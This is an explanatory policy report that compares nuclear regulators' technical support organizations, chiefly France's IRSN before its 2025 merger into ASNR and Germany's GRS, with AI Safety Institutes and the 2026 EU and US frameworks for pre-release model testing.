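# Nuclear regulators' technical support organizations as models for AI Safety Institutes

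## What does a technical support organization do for a nuclear regulator?

The company that runs a nuclear power plant, called the operator, must show that the plant is safe and is responsible for its safety. The regulator is the public authority that grants the plant's licence, sets conditions on it and can take it away. Judging an operator's safety case takes specialists in reactor physics, metallurgy, earthquakes, software and many other fields, and many regulators get part of that expertise from a technical support organization (TSO). A TSO checks the operator's claims and advises the regulator, but it does not grant or refuse licences. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, mostly lack licensing powers too, which is why it makes sense to compare them with TSOs.

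The usual definition of a technical support organization (TSO) comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the safety standards that national regulators draw on. The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, published in 2018, defines a TSO as an organization or unit "designated, or otherwise recognized by a regulatory body and/or a government" to give the regulator expertise and services on nuclear and radiation safety. Because the definition depends on recognition, a TSO can be either a department inside the regulator or a separate company. A panel of individual consultants does not qualify, because a TSO has to maintain its expertise over the long term.

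Under Requirement 20 of the IAEA's General Safety Requirements Part 1, regulators must obtain expert advice as necessary, "but this shall not relieve the regulatory body of its assigned responsibilities". A TSO's review does not relieve the operator of its responsibilities either, and even a good review cannot make up for the operator's missing or poor safety analysis.

TSOs mainly review safety cases. They also help draft regulations, study incidents at other plants, monitor radiation in the environment, train inspectors and advise in emergencies. In South Korea, the law entrusts some inspections to the TSO itself.

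### A French safety file: the cracked pipes of 2021

Before 2025, the French nuclear operator EDF dealt with two public bodies, the regulator ASN and the expert institute IRSN. *Les conséquences d’une éventuelle réorganisation de l’ASN et de l’IRSN* (Fugit and Piednoir, 2023), a report for the French parliament's science office, describes the normal process. The operator made a technical proposal, and ASN had IRSN examine it. On sensitive subjects, ASN also consulted a standing group of outside experts before it decided.

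In October 2021, EDF's inspectors were checking pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor for thermal fatigue when they found cracks of another kind. EDF attributed them to stress corrosion, in which mechanical load and an aggressive chemical environment together crack a susceptible metal. Nobody had expected it in these stainless steel pipes, and it was very hard to detect with standard ultrasonic checks. EDF found similar cracks at Penly 1, and during 2022 it stopped twelve reactors to examine and repair them.

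The pipes belonged to the safety injection system, which sends water into the reactor when it loses coolant. A sudden rush of cold water could break a cracked line, so the system might fail when the plant needed it. EDF mainly argued that the pipes would hold despite the cracks. ASN asked EDF to assume they would not and work out what would happen if two injection lines broke completely at once. The plants' existing safety reports covered the loss of only one line.

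IRSN's *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2023) reports that EDF simulated the case for its 1,300-megawatt reactors with CATHARE 2, a code that models the flow of water and heat through a reactor. EDF assumed that all the water sent into the two broken lines was lost and that outside power failed just as the reactor shut down. For some other inputs it used realistic values where a formal safety demonstration would use pessimistic ones, and it left out the extra equipment failure that such a demonstration normally adds. In the simulation, the cladding (the metal tubes around the fuel) heated up but stayed well below the safety limit because the intact lines kept supplying water.

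ASN put three questions to IRSN. Were EDF's assumptions acceptable? Did the two-break scenario cover the other situations that might arise? And did EDF's conclusions follow? IRSN (2022) answered on 21 July in an opinion of two pages. It accepted the realistic inputs, since EDF was testing how much the plant could take and did not offer the study as its main proof of safety. But it raised two objections:

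- Partial breaks in several lines, up to four, could harm the core more than two complete breaks with the same total opening, because the reactor might lose more water.
- Some input assumptions were debatable, and EDF had relaxed or ignored uncertainties that it should have kept, notably those covering known gaps in the validation of its software.

IRSN then did its own calculations to see how much accounting for these objections would reduce EDF's margin. In these, the heating of the cladding stayed limited and a notable margin remained. IRSN concluded that it had reasonable assurance that the reactors would meet the safety criteria for two complete breaks and for several partial ones. This supported EDF's conclusion and extended it to a scenario that EDF had not studied.

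The regulator, ASN, took its position five days later in *Découverte de fissures de corrosion sous contrainte sur plusieurs réacteurs du parc* (2022). It judged EDF's overall strategy appropriate but considered one inspection, planned for 2024 at the Belleville 2 reactor, too late. ASN also questioned EDF's claim that the cracks would grow by no more than half a millimetre a year, and noted that one crack at Civaux, 6.48 millimetres deep, went beyond what EDF's mechanical calculations covered. Some of this scrutiny came from ASN's own specialists in pressure equipment.

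The standing group for nuclear pressure equipment met only after that, in September and October 2022. Such groups include people from universities, inspection bodies, civil society, foreign authorities and the operators, although EDF did not take part in the session that drafted the October opinion. In that opinion, GP ESPN's *Avis complémentaire* (2022), the group noted IRSN's finding on the broken pipes and considered several partial breaks more plausible than two complete ones. The group was more critical of EDF on other points. It advised caution on the growth rate, wanted EDF to prove its new ultrasonic method on realistic cracks as well as artificial ones, and warned that replacing pipes with identical ones could bring the same defects back.

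EDF presented an inspection plan for 2023 to 2025 in December 2022 and revised it at ASN's request. ASN agreed to the revised plan in March 2023. According to ASN's *Corrosion sous contrainte* (2023), the plan included lines that EDF did not consider sensitive, partly to test whether EDF had classified them correctly.

The actual sequence was therefore more of a loop than the textbook route, with the regulator taking one position before the standing group met and another afterwards. Fugit and Piednoir see a continuum between expertise and decision, and note that ASN did not send everything to IRSN. ASN was handling 74% of the 40 periodic safety reviews then under way entirely in-house, including reviews of research, waste and fuel-cycle facilities.

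Outsiders could still compare published documents to see what each group of experts had advised ASN and where ASN had departed from that advice. French law provided for the publication of IRSN's opinions, according to ASN's report for 2023. From 2009 ASN also published its questions to the standing groups, their answers and the positions it then took.

### Why a TSO does research and writes software

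IRSN could quantify its objections because it could simulate the accident itself. A TSO without simulation codes could read EDF's calculation and question the inputs, but it would have to ask EDF to rerun the calculation to find out how much changing an input affected the result.

Simulation codes in turn depend on research. Reviewers can trust a simulation only where someone has compared it with experiments, and they need to know those experiments to spot the gaps. The pipe cracking also involved chemistry, and in September 2022 IRSN recommended tighter control of oxygen in the pipework, a subject it had been researching for years. According to a hearing record of the Assemblée nationale, research accounts for 40% of IRSN's budget, and the needs of its expert work determine the direction of that research.

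The IAEA adds that research trains new experts, gives a TSO enough staff to handle surges in requests, and lets it investigate problems before they reach the regulator. Research also makes a TSO more expensive.

The IAEA advises a TSO that works for both operators and the regulator to separate the two kinds of work in four ways: different analyses, different people, different equipment and different software or methods. It acknowledges that the last two are often impractical, because there may be no equally reliable alternative, and in that case asks at least for separate teams. A separate team using the same code can catch a bad assumption, but any fault in the code will affect its results too. IRSN's opinion on the cracked pipes does not name the software used for its calculations, so it is unclear whether IRSN used the same code as the operator.

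### Department, institute or company

Not every country has a separate TSO. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Governmental Authorities for Nuclear Activities in NEA Member and Select Partner Countries* (2024) shows no external TSO for the United States, Britain or Canada, and no TSO of any kind for Spain, Sweden or Switzerland. Hungary relies on a network of institutes. *Setting up a National Technical and Scientific Support Organization* (Sneve, 2024), the record of a workshop with participants from 16 countries, reports that no single model suits every situation.

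The IAEA's figures for 2015 give an idea of the range, though they cover nuclear and radiation safety broadly rather than reactor work alone.

| TSO | Form | Funding | Budget | Permanent TSO staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Support Branch, Canada | Department of the regulator | Public | €24 million | 280 |
| IRSN, France | Separate public institute | Mixed | €280 million | 1,624 |
| GRS, Germany | Non-profit company with mixed owners | Mixed | €60 million | 350 |
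| Amec Foster Wheeler's regulatory support arm, Britain | Commercial contractor | Public | Not given | 55 |

A technical support organization is simplest to call on when it is a department of the regulator, as in the United States and Japan. The regulator needs no tender or contract, and the experts know its procedures. Conflicts of interest are less likely because the department normally serves nobody else. But it has no competitors, and the IAEA warns that it must take special care to keep its knowledge current. Its funding and staff positions come out of the regulator's own, so research competes with inspection and licensing for both.

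A separate institute can set its own research agenda and speak under its own name without being independent of the state. In France, the nuclear regulator, ASN, was legally an independent authority, whereas its technical support organization, IRSN, answered to five ministries. ASN's chairman sat on IRSN's board, and ASN guided the planning of the technical support it received. Supporting ASN was only part of IRSN's work, taking up the equivalent of 422 full-time posts at an institute that employed 1,789 people at the end of 2024. IRSN has since merged with ASN to form ASNR (2025).

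Pay and recruitment strongly influence what form a TSO takes, because it hires from the same small pool as the industry and the research laboratories. A 1998 French parliamentary report proposed an expert agency of this kind, but said it would succeed only if its staff had the same terms as those at the CEA, the atomic energy commission, and could move easily between the agency and research bodies. A company has more freedom to set pay. GRS, for example, can pay above the collectively agreed wage scale if its supervisory board consents. But a company usually lacks a guaranteed income, and the IAEA considers a stable budget essential because a TSO has to pay for expertise between requests as well as during them.

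### GRS and the TÜVs

The Gesellschaft für Anlagen- und Reaktorsicherheit (GRS), a non-profit limited company, has been Germany's central expert organization for nuclear safety since 1977. It has 355 employees at four sites and orders of around €50 million a year, according to its *Facts & figures*. The federal government holds about 46% of the shares, and the TÜVs, Germany's non-state technical inspection organizations, together hold another 46%. Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia have about 4% each.

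Those small holdings give the public shareholders a majority, 53.85% according to Bundesumweltministerium's *Global Research for Safety*, the environment ministry's account of the company. The federal government appoints five members of the supervisory board, the two states appoint one each and the TÜVs appoint five. The board chooses the two managing directors, who need its consent for research programmes, financial plans and major reorganizations.

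GRS earns its income mainly from publicly funded research projects and expert opinions. GRS's *Company* lists its main clients as the federal environment and research ministries, the office for nuclear waste safety (BASE) and the radiation protection office. State authorities, the European Commission and foreign regulators also commission work.

This set-up protects GRS from plant operators better than from the government. The environment ministry regulates nuclear safety, buys much of GRS's work and supplies the chair of its board. The IAEA holds that a TSO should be independent and not under the regulator's full control, and the TÜVs' stake at least prevents full control. A different conflict could arise over waste, because GRS also does commissioned work for BGE, the federal company that builds and runs waste repositories, while BASE supervises BGE. The IAEA wants separate people to do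 separate analyses in such cases.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the TÜVs, along with GRS, as German TSOs, and it names both the federal ministry and the authorities of the states (Länder) as regulators. The Länder license and supervise individual plants, and the ministry oversees their work. Section 20 of the Atomic Energy Act allows the authorities to call in outside experts, and the Länder have long used the TÜVs to examine operators' documents and check components on site. The TÜVs report to the authority, which makes the decision.

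Under section 21 of the same Act, the authority recovers the expert's fee from the licence holder, as long as the amount is reasonable for the work. Unlike in an ordinary commercial audit, the authority picks the expert, sets the questions and receives the report, so the licence holder cannot choose a lenient TÜV, at least not directly.

Some risk of a conflict of interest remains, because the TÜVs are businesses that also inspect installations for industrial customers. The IAEA's standards require arrangements to keep advisers free of such conflicts. If the only available adviser has a potential conflict, the regulator has to monitor its work and examine its advice with that in mind. In Germany, the federal ministry can also ask GRS for a second view, but the TÜVs own nearly half of GRS, so that view is not fully independent of theirs.

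Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, and GRS has had to maintain its knowledge without domestic plants to apply it to. Its decline in size looks modest. The ministry's figures for 2015 show 440 staff and €53 million in revenue, while GRS now has 355 staff and about €50 million in orders. Even the fall in staff is uncertain, since the IAEA counted only 350 permanent TSO staff in 2015.

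Some of the work continues after the reactors close, because dismantling plants and storing and disposing of their waste will take decades. Other work comes from abroad. The Netherlands uses GRS as one of its TSOs, and 255 institutions in more than 40 countries run GRS's simulation codes, which gives its reactor specialists a reason to keep those codes up to date. Neither kind of work quite replaces a stream of problems like the cracks at Civaux, where experts had to judge an operating plant under time pressure. GRS is also paid order by order, so its reactor expertise will last only as long as ministries and foreign clients keep paying for it.

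## Why did France merge its expert institute into its regulator?

France merged IRSN into ASN mainly because the government wanted safety reviews to run more smoothly while the country prepared to build new reactors. No accident or failed review prompted the change. Two parliamentary reports examined the idea in mid-2023, and both found the existing system had worked well. One still recommended a merger, while the other urged the government to drop the plan.

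### How IRSN became separate

The French atomic energy commission (CEA), founded in 1945, at first designed nuclear installations, ran them and judged their safety. In 1973 the state moved safety oversight to a small service in the industry ministry. The service started with three engineers and had no experts of its own, so it relied on the CEA, which still operated nuclear installations. Fugit and Piednoir recount that the government considered taking the experts out of the CEA, but trade unions saw this as the start of the commission's break-up. The compromise, in 1976, was to create a safety institute, IPSN, inside the CEA.

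The Chernobyl accident of 1986 damaged public trust, partly because of a dispute over what the French had been told about the radioactive cloud. Scandals over contaminated blood and mad cow disease followed in the 1990s. These crises led France to separate the assessment of risks from their management, according to *L’évaluation du système dual en matière de sûreté nucléaire* (Dufour and Rome, 2023), a report for the National Assembly's finance committee. The idea was that experts would judge more independently if they were not responsible for the decision. A law of May 2001 provided for a new institute, and in 2002 IPSN merged with OPRI, a radiation protection office under the health and labour ministries, to form IRSN.

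This separated the experts from the CEA, which ran installations, and from the regulator. But in 2002 the regulator was still a government department, and it did not become an independent authority, ASN, until 2006.

ASN had 516 staff in 2022. IRSN was more than three times as large, and nearly all its staff had private-sector contracts. Dufour and Rome put IRSN's budget for that year at €276 million. IRSN devoted about 430 full-time equivalents and €83 million to supporting ASN, which received 489 reports, notes and other documents, including 239 formal technical opinions.

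### From press release to law

In February 2022 President Macron announced a revival of nuclear power, including six large reactors of a new design, the EPR2. A year later, on 8 February 2023, the energy transition minister, Agnès Pannier-Runacher, announced that the government would combine IRSN's technical skills with ASN's. She wanted a single independent centre for safety and smoother reviews and decisions as the workload grew. She gave the heads of ASN, IRSN and the CEA until the end of the month to propose first steps.

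On 25 February the government proposed two amendments to a bill on new reactors. They would have transferred expert assessment and research from the expert institute, IRSN, to the regulator, ASN, along with the contracts of the staff who did that work. A committee of the National Assembly adopted the amendments, but the full chamber rejected them by voting for an amendment that reaffirmed the separation between the two bodies. Parliament passed the bill in May without the merger.

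Even people who might have accepted the merger disliked how it was being handled. ASN's staff representatives told Dufour and Rome of their "stupefaction". OPECST, the French parliament's science and technology office, had held a hearing on 16 February and warned that the government should first assess the strengths and weaknesses of the existing system. Otherwise the plan might look like administrative tinkering or, worse, like a way to keep safety control from hindering the reactor programme.

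In April, a Senate committee asked OPECST to study the consequences of a reorganization. In their report, which OPECST adopted on 11 July, Fugit and Piednoir recommended creating a single independent authority by the end of 2024, before the heaviest work on new reactors began. The merger became law on 21 May 2024, and ASNR began work on 1 January 2025. The law's full title gives its purpose as meeting the challenge of the nuclear revival.

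Two of IRSN's activities went elsewhere. Its defence experts moved to the armed forces ministry, because military work did not fit an independent civilian authority. Passive dosimetry, which includes supplying the badges that record workers' radiation doses, went to the CEA. Fugit and Piednoir had considered it awkward for a regulator to run such a commercial service. But the transfer returned part of IRSN to the CEA, the operator from which France had separated its experts two decades earlier.

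### The case for a single authority

Dufour and Rome opposed the merger, but their report contains some of the best evidence for it. ASN's staff representatives told them that complex files were delayed, and that under the latest agreement between the two bodies, IRSN could not start reading a file until ASN had sent it a draft of its questions. Some IRSN specialists were in such demand that ASN occasionally did not consult the institute, so that it could decide on time. Planning and monitoring the shared work took more than thirty meetings a year, in addition to the technical meetings.

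The experts' workload was also about to grow. Besides the EPR2s, they faced ten-year reviews of ageing reactors, a deep repository for radioactive waste, more dismantling, and start-ups' proposals for small reactors of unfamiliar types. Fugit and Piednoir stressed that nuclear safety experts are scarce. A merged body could offer them more varied careers and save on duplicated support services such as IT and human resources.

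The strongest argument for one public voice came from emergencies. Officially, IRSN advised ASN, which advised the government. In exercises, the government sometimes went directly to IRSN because it needed a quick answer, and each body had its own crisis centre. But Dufour and Rome thought a joint crisis centre and clearer roles could solve this without a merger. They also wanted to revise the working agreement, and doubted that adding several hundred people to ASN would speed up its decisions.

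The minister also quoted the national audit court, which had described relations between ASN and IRSN as difficult and permanently tense. This was a weak argument for reform in 2023. The finding dated from 2012 to 2014, the court had noted improvements in 2018 and 2021, and a researcher interviewed by Fugit and Piednoir considered the tension entirely gone.

### Can experts contradict their own authority?

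The unions objected mainly on principle. *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l’IRSN*, by the CGT, one of France's large union confederations, argues that the decision-maker must not control the risk assessment that precedes a decision. The CGT adds that this separation is internationally recognized, especially for health and environmental risks.

Fugit and Piednoir replied that people often misdescribed ASN and IRSN as a power and a counter-power, when expertise and decision-making already overlapped. They argued that the most important division may already have been between ASN's five commissioners and its staff, rather than between that staff and IRSN. They compared the arrangement with France's administrative courts, where a public rapporteur presents an analysis that the judges can reject.

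The reply is accurate about daily work, but it does not fully answer the objection. IRSN's experts had their own management, budget and name, whereas experts who disagree with ASNR's leadership are now disagreeing with their employer. The commissioners and the staff are also not fully separate, because ASNR's president is one of the five commissioners and has authority over the experts.

Several safeguards are meant to limit this problem:

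- The commissioners serve six-year terms that cannot be renewed and take no instructions from the government. They decide the most important matters themselves. ASNR's *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026) counts 29 decisions and 19 formal opinions by them in 2025.
- In 2025, the directorates for safety expertise and safety research were separate from the one that oversees power plants.
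- Standing groups of outside experts still advise on the most important files. The law distinguishes their advice from the work of ASNR's own experts.
- A new ethics commission can examine how ASNR organizes its expertise and advises on conflicts of interest, including when staff want to leave for industry.

Some of these are less solid than others. ASNR's president appoints the members of the ethics commission, which first met on 11 December 2025, almost a year after the merger. The organization chart is also changing. In *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, ASNR's director general, Gupta (2026), reports that management settled the principles for reorganizing the core departments in June 2025. He says they are compatible with the 2024 law, but staff representatives were due to see the detailed plan only in spring 2026.

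The standing groups are probably the most important safeguard, because most of their members do not work for ASNR. But on most subjects they start from a report by ASNR's own staff. Before the merger, ASN could turn to another body for a second opinion if IRSN and an operator disagreed deeply. ASNR can still buy outside expertise, but in 2025 it spent only €186,000 of its €359 million budget on it.

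#### When the public sees the advice

From 2016, IRSN's opinions on simpler files became public 15 to 30 days after it sent them to ASN, though the two bodies could agree to delay sensitive ones. If ASN took months to decide, the public could read the advice first and press the regulator to follow it. The normal delay would put publication after the decision when ASN decided within days, as it did over the cracked pipes in July 2022.

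Fugit and Piednoir wanted the new authority to keep publishing expert reports separately from its decisions, but to release both at the same time. This would keep any disagreement on record but remove the chance to use it before the decision. They suggested this to ease tensions, because they thought some difference between advice and decision was normal and people had read too much into it.

Under the 2024 law and articles 39 to 41 of its rules of procedure, ASNR publishes its experts' opinions, with the stated aim of clarifying the link between advice and decisions. It has also continued ASN's practice of publishing its exchanges with the standing groups. It is harder to check whether experts now soften an opinion before it is final, because readers of a published opinion can't see what the experts left out. This was also true of IRSN's opinions.

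Publication matters especially to the local information committees, in which councillors, unions, associations and specialists follow the nuclear sites in their area. Their national association, ANCCLI, represents 35 committees and has its own group of scientific experts, but this group is much smaller than IRSN. ANCCLI's members also sit on some of the standing groups, and it runs technical discussions with ASNR on major issues, including the waste repository and the reviews of older reactors. This lets ANCCLI question the experts before a decision, which it cannot do by reading an opinion published afterwards.

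### Research, pay and the cost of merging

Dufour and Rome feared that research would suffer. IRSN's legal form allowed it to sign partnerships with industry and sell services, but they expected such partnerships to be much harder or even impossible for an independent authority. Urgent casework might also take researchers away from their research. Fugit and Piednoir answered that the new body should have a dedicated research department and the legal status of a research organization.

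The worst version of this fear has not come true. ASNR takes part in 25 European research projects under the Euratom programme, still works with nuclear companies, and expected €25 million of income from outside the state budget in 2025. A scientific council of eight to fifteen outsiders is meant to advise it on research and may raise concerns without being asked. ASNR was still forming this council when it wrote its report on 2025.

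The change in funding could matter more in the long run. IRSN used to receive about €60 million a year from a tax on operators reserved for it by law. Operators still pay, but the money now goes to the general state budget, and ASNR depends on what Parliament votes each year. The old arrangement gave IRSN only limited protection, since the tax was capped and the state's main grant fell from €202 million in 2012 to €167 million in 2022. But it gave the institute one source of income that did not compete directly with other public spending.

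Staffing was the other big worry. Pay at both bodies was often lower than in industry for similar skills, and Dufour and Rome expected a merger to make the jobs less attractive by creating years of uncertainty. They pointed to Cerema, a public agency for planning and infrastructure that took eight years to integrate the bodies it was made from. Fugit and Piednoir also expected an initial dip in performance. They proposed more staff and better pay, and said a merger could not succeed without growing resources.

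The budget has not obviously met that condition. In the 2026 budget bill, ASNR's limit on posts stayed at 2,025 full-time equivalents, and its total funding fell from €359 million to €350 million. Funding for staff rose slightly, but all other funding fell by about a tenth, even though from 2026 ASNR also has to cover most of the running costs that the economy ministry used to pay.

ASNR employed 2,126 people at the end of 2025, of whom 1,607 had employee contracts and 495 were public officials. The two groups came with different rules on pay and representation, and management and unions have given themselves until 2027 to negotiate new collective agreements. ASNR has fewer staff than IRSN and ASN had combined before the merger, but some staff moved to the CEA or the armed forces ministry, so the difference is not the number of people who resigned. Recruitment was already difficult in 2022,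 when IRSN's workforce shrank by about 4%.

Gupta thinks it is useful for some staff to move between ASNR and the companies it regulates, because this spreads technical knowledge and a culture of safety. It may also help attract people who do not want to spend their whole career in a public authority. But an expert who hopes to work for EDF later has a reason to avoid annoying EDF now. This conflict of interest already existed before the merger, and the ethics commission advises on it.

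### Experts inside the regulator in the United States and Japan

France is not unusual in combining the two functions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had its own research office since it opened in 1975, and it also pays national laboratories for technical work. Its five commissioners oversee a large technical staff. An outside committee established by law, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews major licence applications and publishes its conclusions. Employees who disagree with a technical position can file a "differing professional opinion", which managers must answer.

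The last procedure deals directly with the problem of experts contradicting their own employer. ASNR's internal alert system covers offences, threats to the public interest and breaches of the law, but a dispute over whether a calculation leaves enough margin would often fall outside those categories.

Several people warned Fugit and Piednoir against copying the Americans. They described US regulation as an audit against a fixed list of rules, which can tempt an operator to tick boxes and leave the thinking to the regulator. The two rapporteurs had not been able to visit the United States and acknowledged that this description was probably simplified. Even if it is accurate, the criticism concerns the style of regulation, and a regulator can rely on checklists or on open technical debate whether its experts work in-house or in a separate institute.

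Japan merged its expert organization into its regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Before the accident, the regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and got much of its technical support from a separate organization, JNES, founded in 2003. The parliamentary inquiry into the accident found that the regulators lacked expertise and had become too close to the operators. A new Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA in September 2012. It absorbed JNES in March 2014 to strengthen its technical competence, as the law that created the Authority had intended.

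The Japanese case shows that a separate expert body does not make up for a weak regulator. It supports the French merger less than it might seem to, because ASN was already independent and had considerable expertise of its own. Japan was repairing a failed system, whereas France changed one that its parliamentary rapporteurs considered sound.

### Results so far

It is too early to say whether the merger has made French reviews faster or better. ASNR's *Report on the state of nuclear safety and radiation protection in France* for 2025 describes the authority as "fully operational". During the year, the standing groups gave opinions on the ten-year review of the 1,300-megawatt reactors and on several parts of the EPR2 design. ASNR also set up the single crisis centre that both parliamentary reports had wanted. But by March 2026, according to Gupta, it had merged most of its support departments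 and had not yet reorganized the ones that do the reviews, inspections and research. Any gain in speed from bringing experts and case officers together would have to come mainly from that reorganization.

Counting opinions will not settle the matter either, because output was falling before the two bodies merged. ASNR's *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (2025) reports that IRSN sent ASN 399 documents in 2024, including 179 opinions, both well below the figures for 2022. A fair test would compare how long similar files take, and how often the published advice differs from the decision, before and after 2025.

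The 2024 law requires ASNR to report to Parliament on how the reform has gone, with the second report due by 1 July 2026. ASNR has also been preparing for a 2027 review by foreign regulators, organized through the IAEA.

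## How closely do AI Safety Institutes resemble these organizations?

AI Safety Institutes (AISIs) do much the same work as nuclear TSOs. Both check companies' claims about their products, do their own research and advise people with more power. The main difference is that a TSO advises a regulator that can refuse a licence, while most AISIs have no such regulator to advise and can test unreleased models only because developers let them.

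Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluated AI models by testing what they could do and how they behaved, for example whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also did research, worked on standards and coordinated with other governments. Critics already worried that the institutes' closeness to industry might affect their impartiality.

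### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's institute, which changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports having more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The £66 million is more than GRS takes in orders, but IRSN's budget was several times larger than either. By December 2025 the institute had evaluated over 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

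The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It belongs to NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

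France announced its institute, INESIA, in early 2025. It groups existing bodies, including the computer science institute Inria and the national metrology laboratory LNE, and has no separate legal status. France's AI evaluators therefore work in several organizations, whereas its nuclear experts have been brought together in one.

The European Union gave the role of AI safety institute to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and also enforces the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* called the office an outlier because it was the only member of the international network with regulatory powers.

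### A point-by-point comparison

No published study seems to have compared an AISI with a TSO in detail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and describes no such comparison. The comparison below is therefore original, and its example of a TSO is IRSN before the merger.

| | IRSN before 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
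|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | The regulator (ASN) and several ministries | The British government, allied governments and developers | US agencies and developers |
| Access | The operator must submit a safety case to the regulator | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer |
| Research and tools | Accident simulation codes and a large research programme | Its own test software, in-house research and over £15 million in grants | Joint research with developers and NIST's measurement science |
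| Who can stop the product | ASN | No dedicated AI regulator | The Commerce Department, to some extent, through export controls |
| Funding | State grant, a tax on operators and contracts | Government, £66 million a year | Government, $10 million for its predecessor in 2024/25 |
| Publication | The law provided for publication of its opinions | Publishes many findings and tools by choice | Early agreements did not provide for public reporting |
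| Safety criteria | Established limits, such as the one for fuel cladding | Thresholds under development in 2024 | A classified threshold for hacking ability, which another agency sets |

AISIs most closely resemble these organizations in their research and tools. They can test a developer's claims for themselves, as IRSN could with its simulations of the cracked pipes. The British institute wrote and open-sourced a testing framework called Inspect. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

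An AISI depends more on the company's cooperation than a TSO does. A TSO can simulate an accident without access to the reactor if it has the plant's technical data and a good simulation code. An AISI needs the model itself, and before release only the developer can provide it.

It is also less clear who an AISI's client is. IRSN gave its opinions on EDF's files to ASN. The British institute gives its findings to both the government and the developer, and tries to help the developer improve its safeguards. CAISI is the US government's main point of contact for the AI industry. Serving government and working with industry are both useful, but the IAEA would want a nuclear TSO that did both to use separate teams.

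### Testing without a regulator

Voluntary testing can change a product. According to CEPA, a think tank openly enthusiastic about the British institute, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. CEPA acknowledges, however, that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or governments.

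OpenAI had good reasons to fix those weaknesses, and presumably could do so without giving up the launch. The case is weak evidence of what a developer would do if a tester found a problem that would take six months to fix. ASN could require EDF to do extra calculations and revise its inspection plan, but a developer that disagrees with an AISI can release the model anyway unless some other authority steps in.

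Voluntary access is also uneven across countries. According to CEPA, in 2026 the British institute was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to evaluate the safety of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The institute published its evaluation within a week. Other governments could read the results but could not test the model to check them.

Having no power to punish can help an institute, because a company may show more of its work to a partner than to an enforcer. The Centre for Future Generations expected the EU's AI Office to find it harder to build trust because it acts as both. A nuclear operator may also be guarded with its regulator, but it must still submit a safety case.

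### Article 92 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives the European Commission some of the powers that AISIs lack. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

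A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The Act scheduled these powers to start on 2 August 2026, so by early December the Commission had had only four months to use them.

On paper, this closely resembles the relationship between a nuclear regulator and its TSO, with two important differences. First, nuclear operators need a licence before they can run a plant, but developers can release a general-purpose model in the EU without one, so the Commission may have to act when people are already using the model.

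The second difference is that individual experts whom the Commission appoints for a single evaluation would not amount to a TSO under the IAEA's definition. A standing institute with its own staff and test software would come closer, and Article 92 seems to allow the Commission to use one.

### The American framework of June 2026

The US government gained influence over model releases with much less legal backing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

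Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consultative role. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access too, and the models did not return until 1 July. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. By 8 July the administration had reportedly cleared the model for a broad launch.

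The Center for American Progress, a think tank politically opposed to the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases. Still, the government kept one company's models off the market for more than two weeks and delayed the full release of another's, so "voluntary" is at best an incomplete description.

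The legal basis is narrower than a nuclear regulator's. Just Security points out that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress, and that the order invokes no such authority. Export-control law gives the Commerce Department real power, but Congress wrote it to control exports, not to set up a general safety review.

The framework also lacks the openness that made it possible to check the French system. The administration finalized its tests in early August, but *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official would not immediately say how the administration would measure or report the results. The framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asks which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question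 matters a great deal to the British institute, since most of the developers it works with are American.

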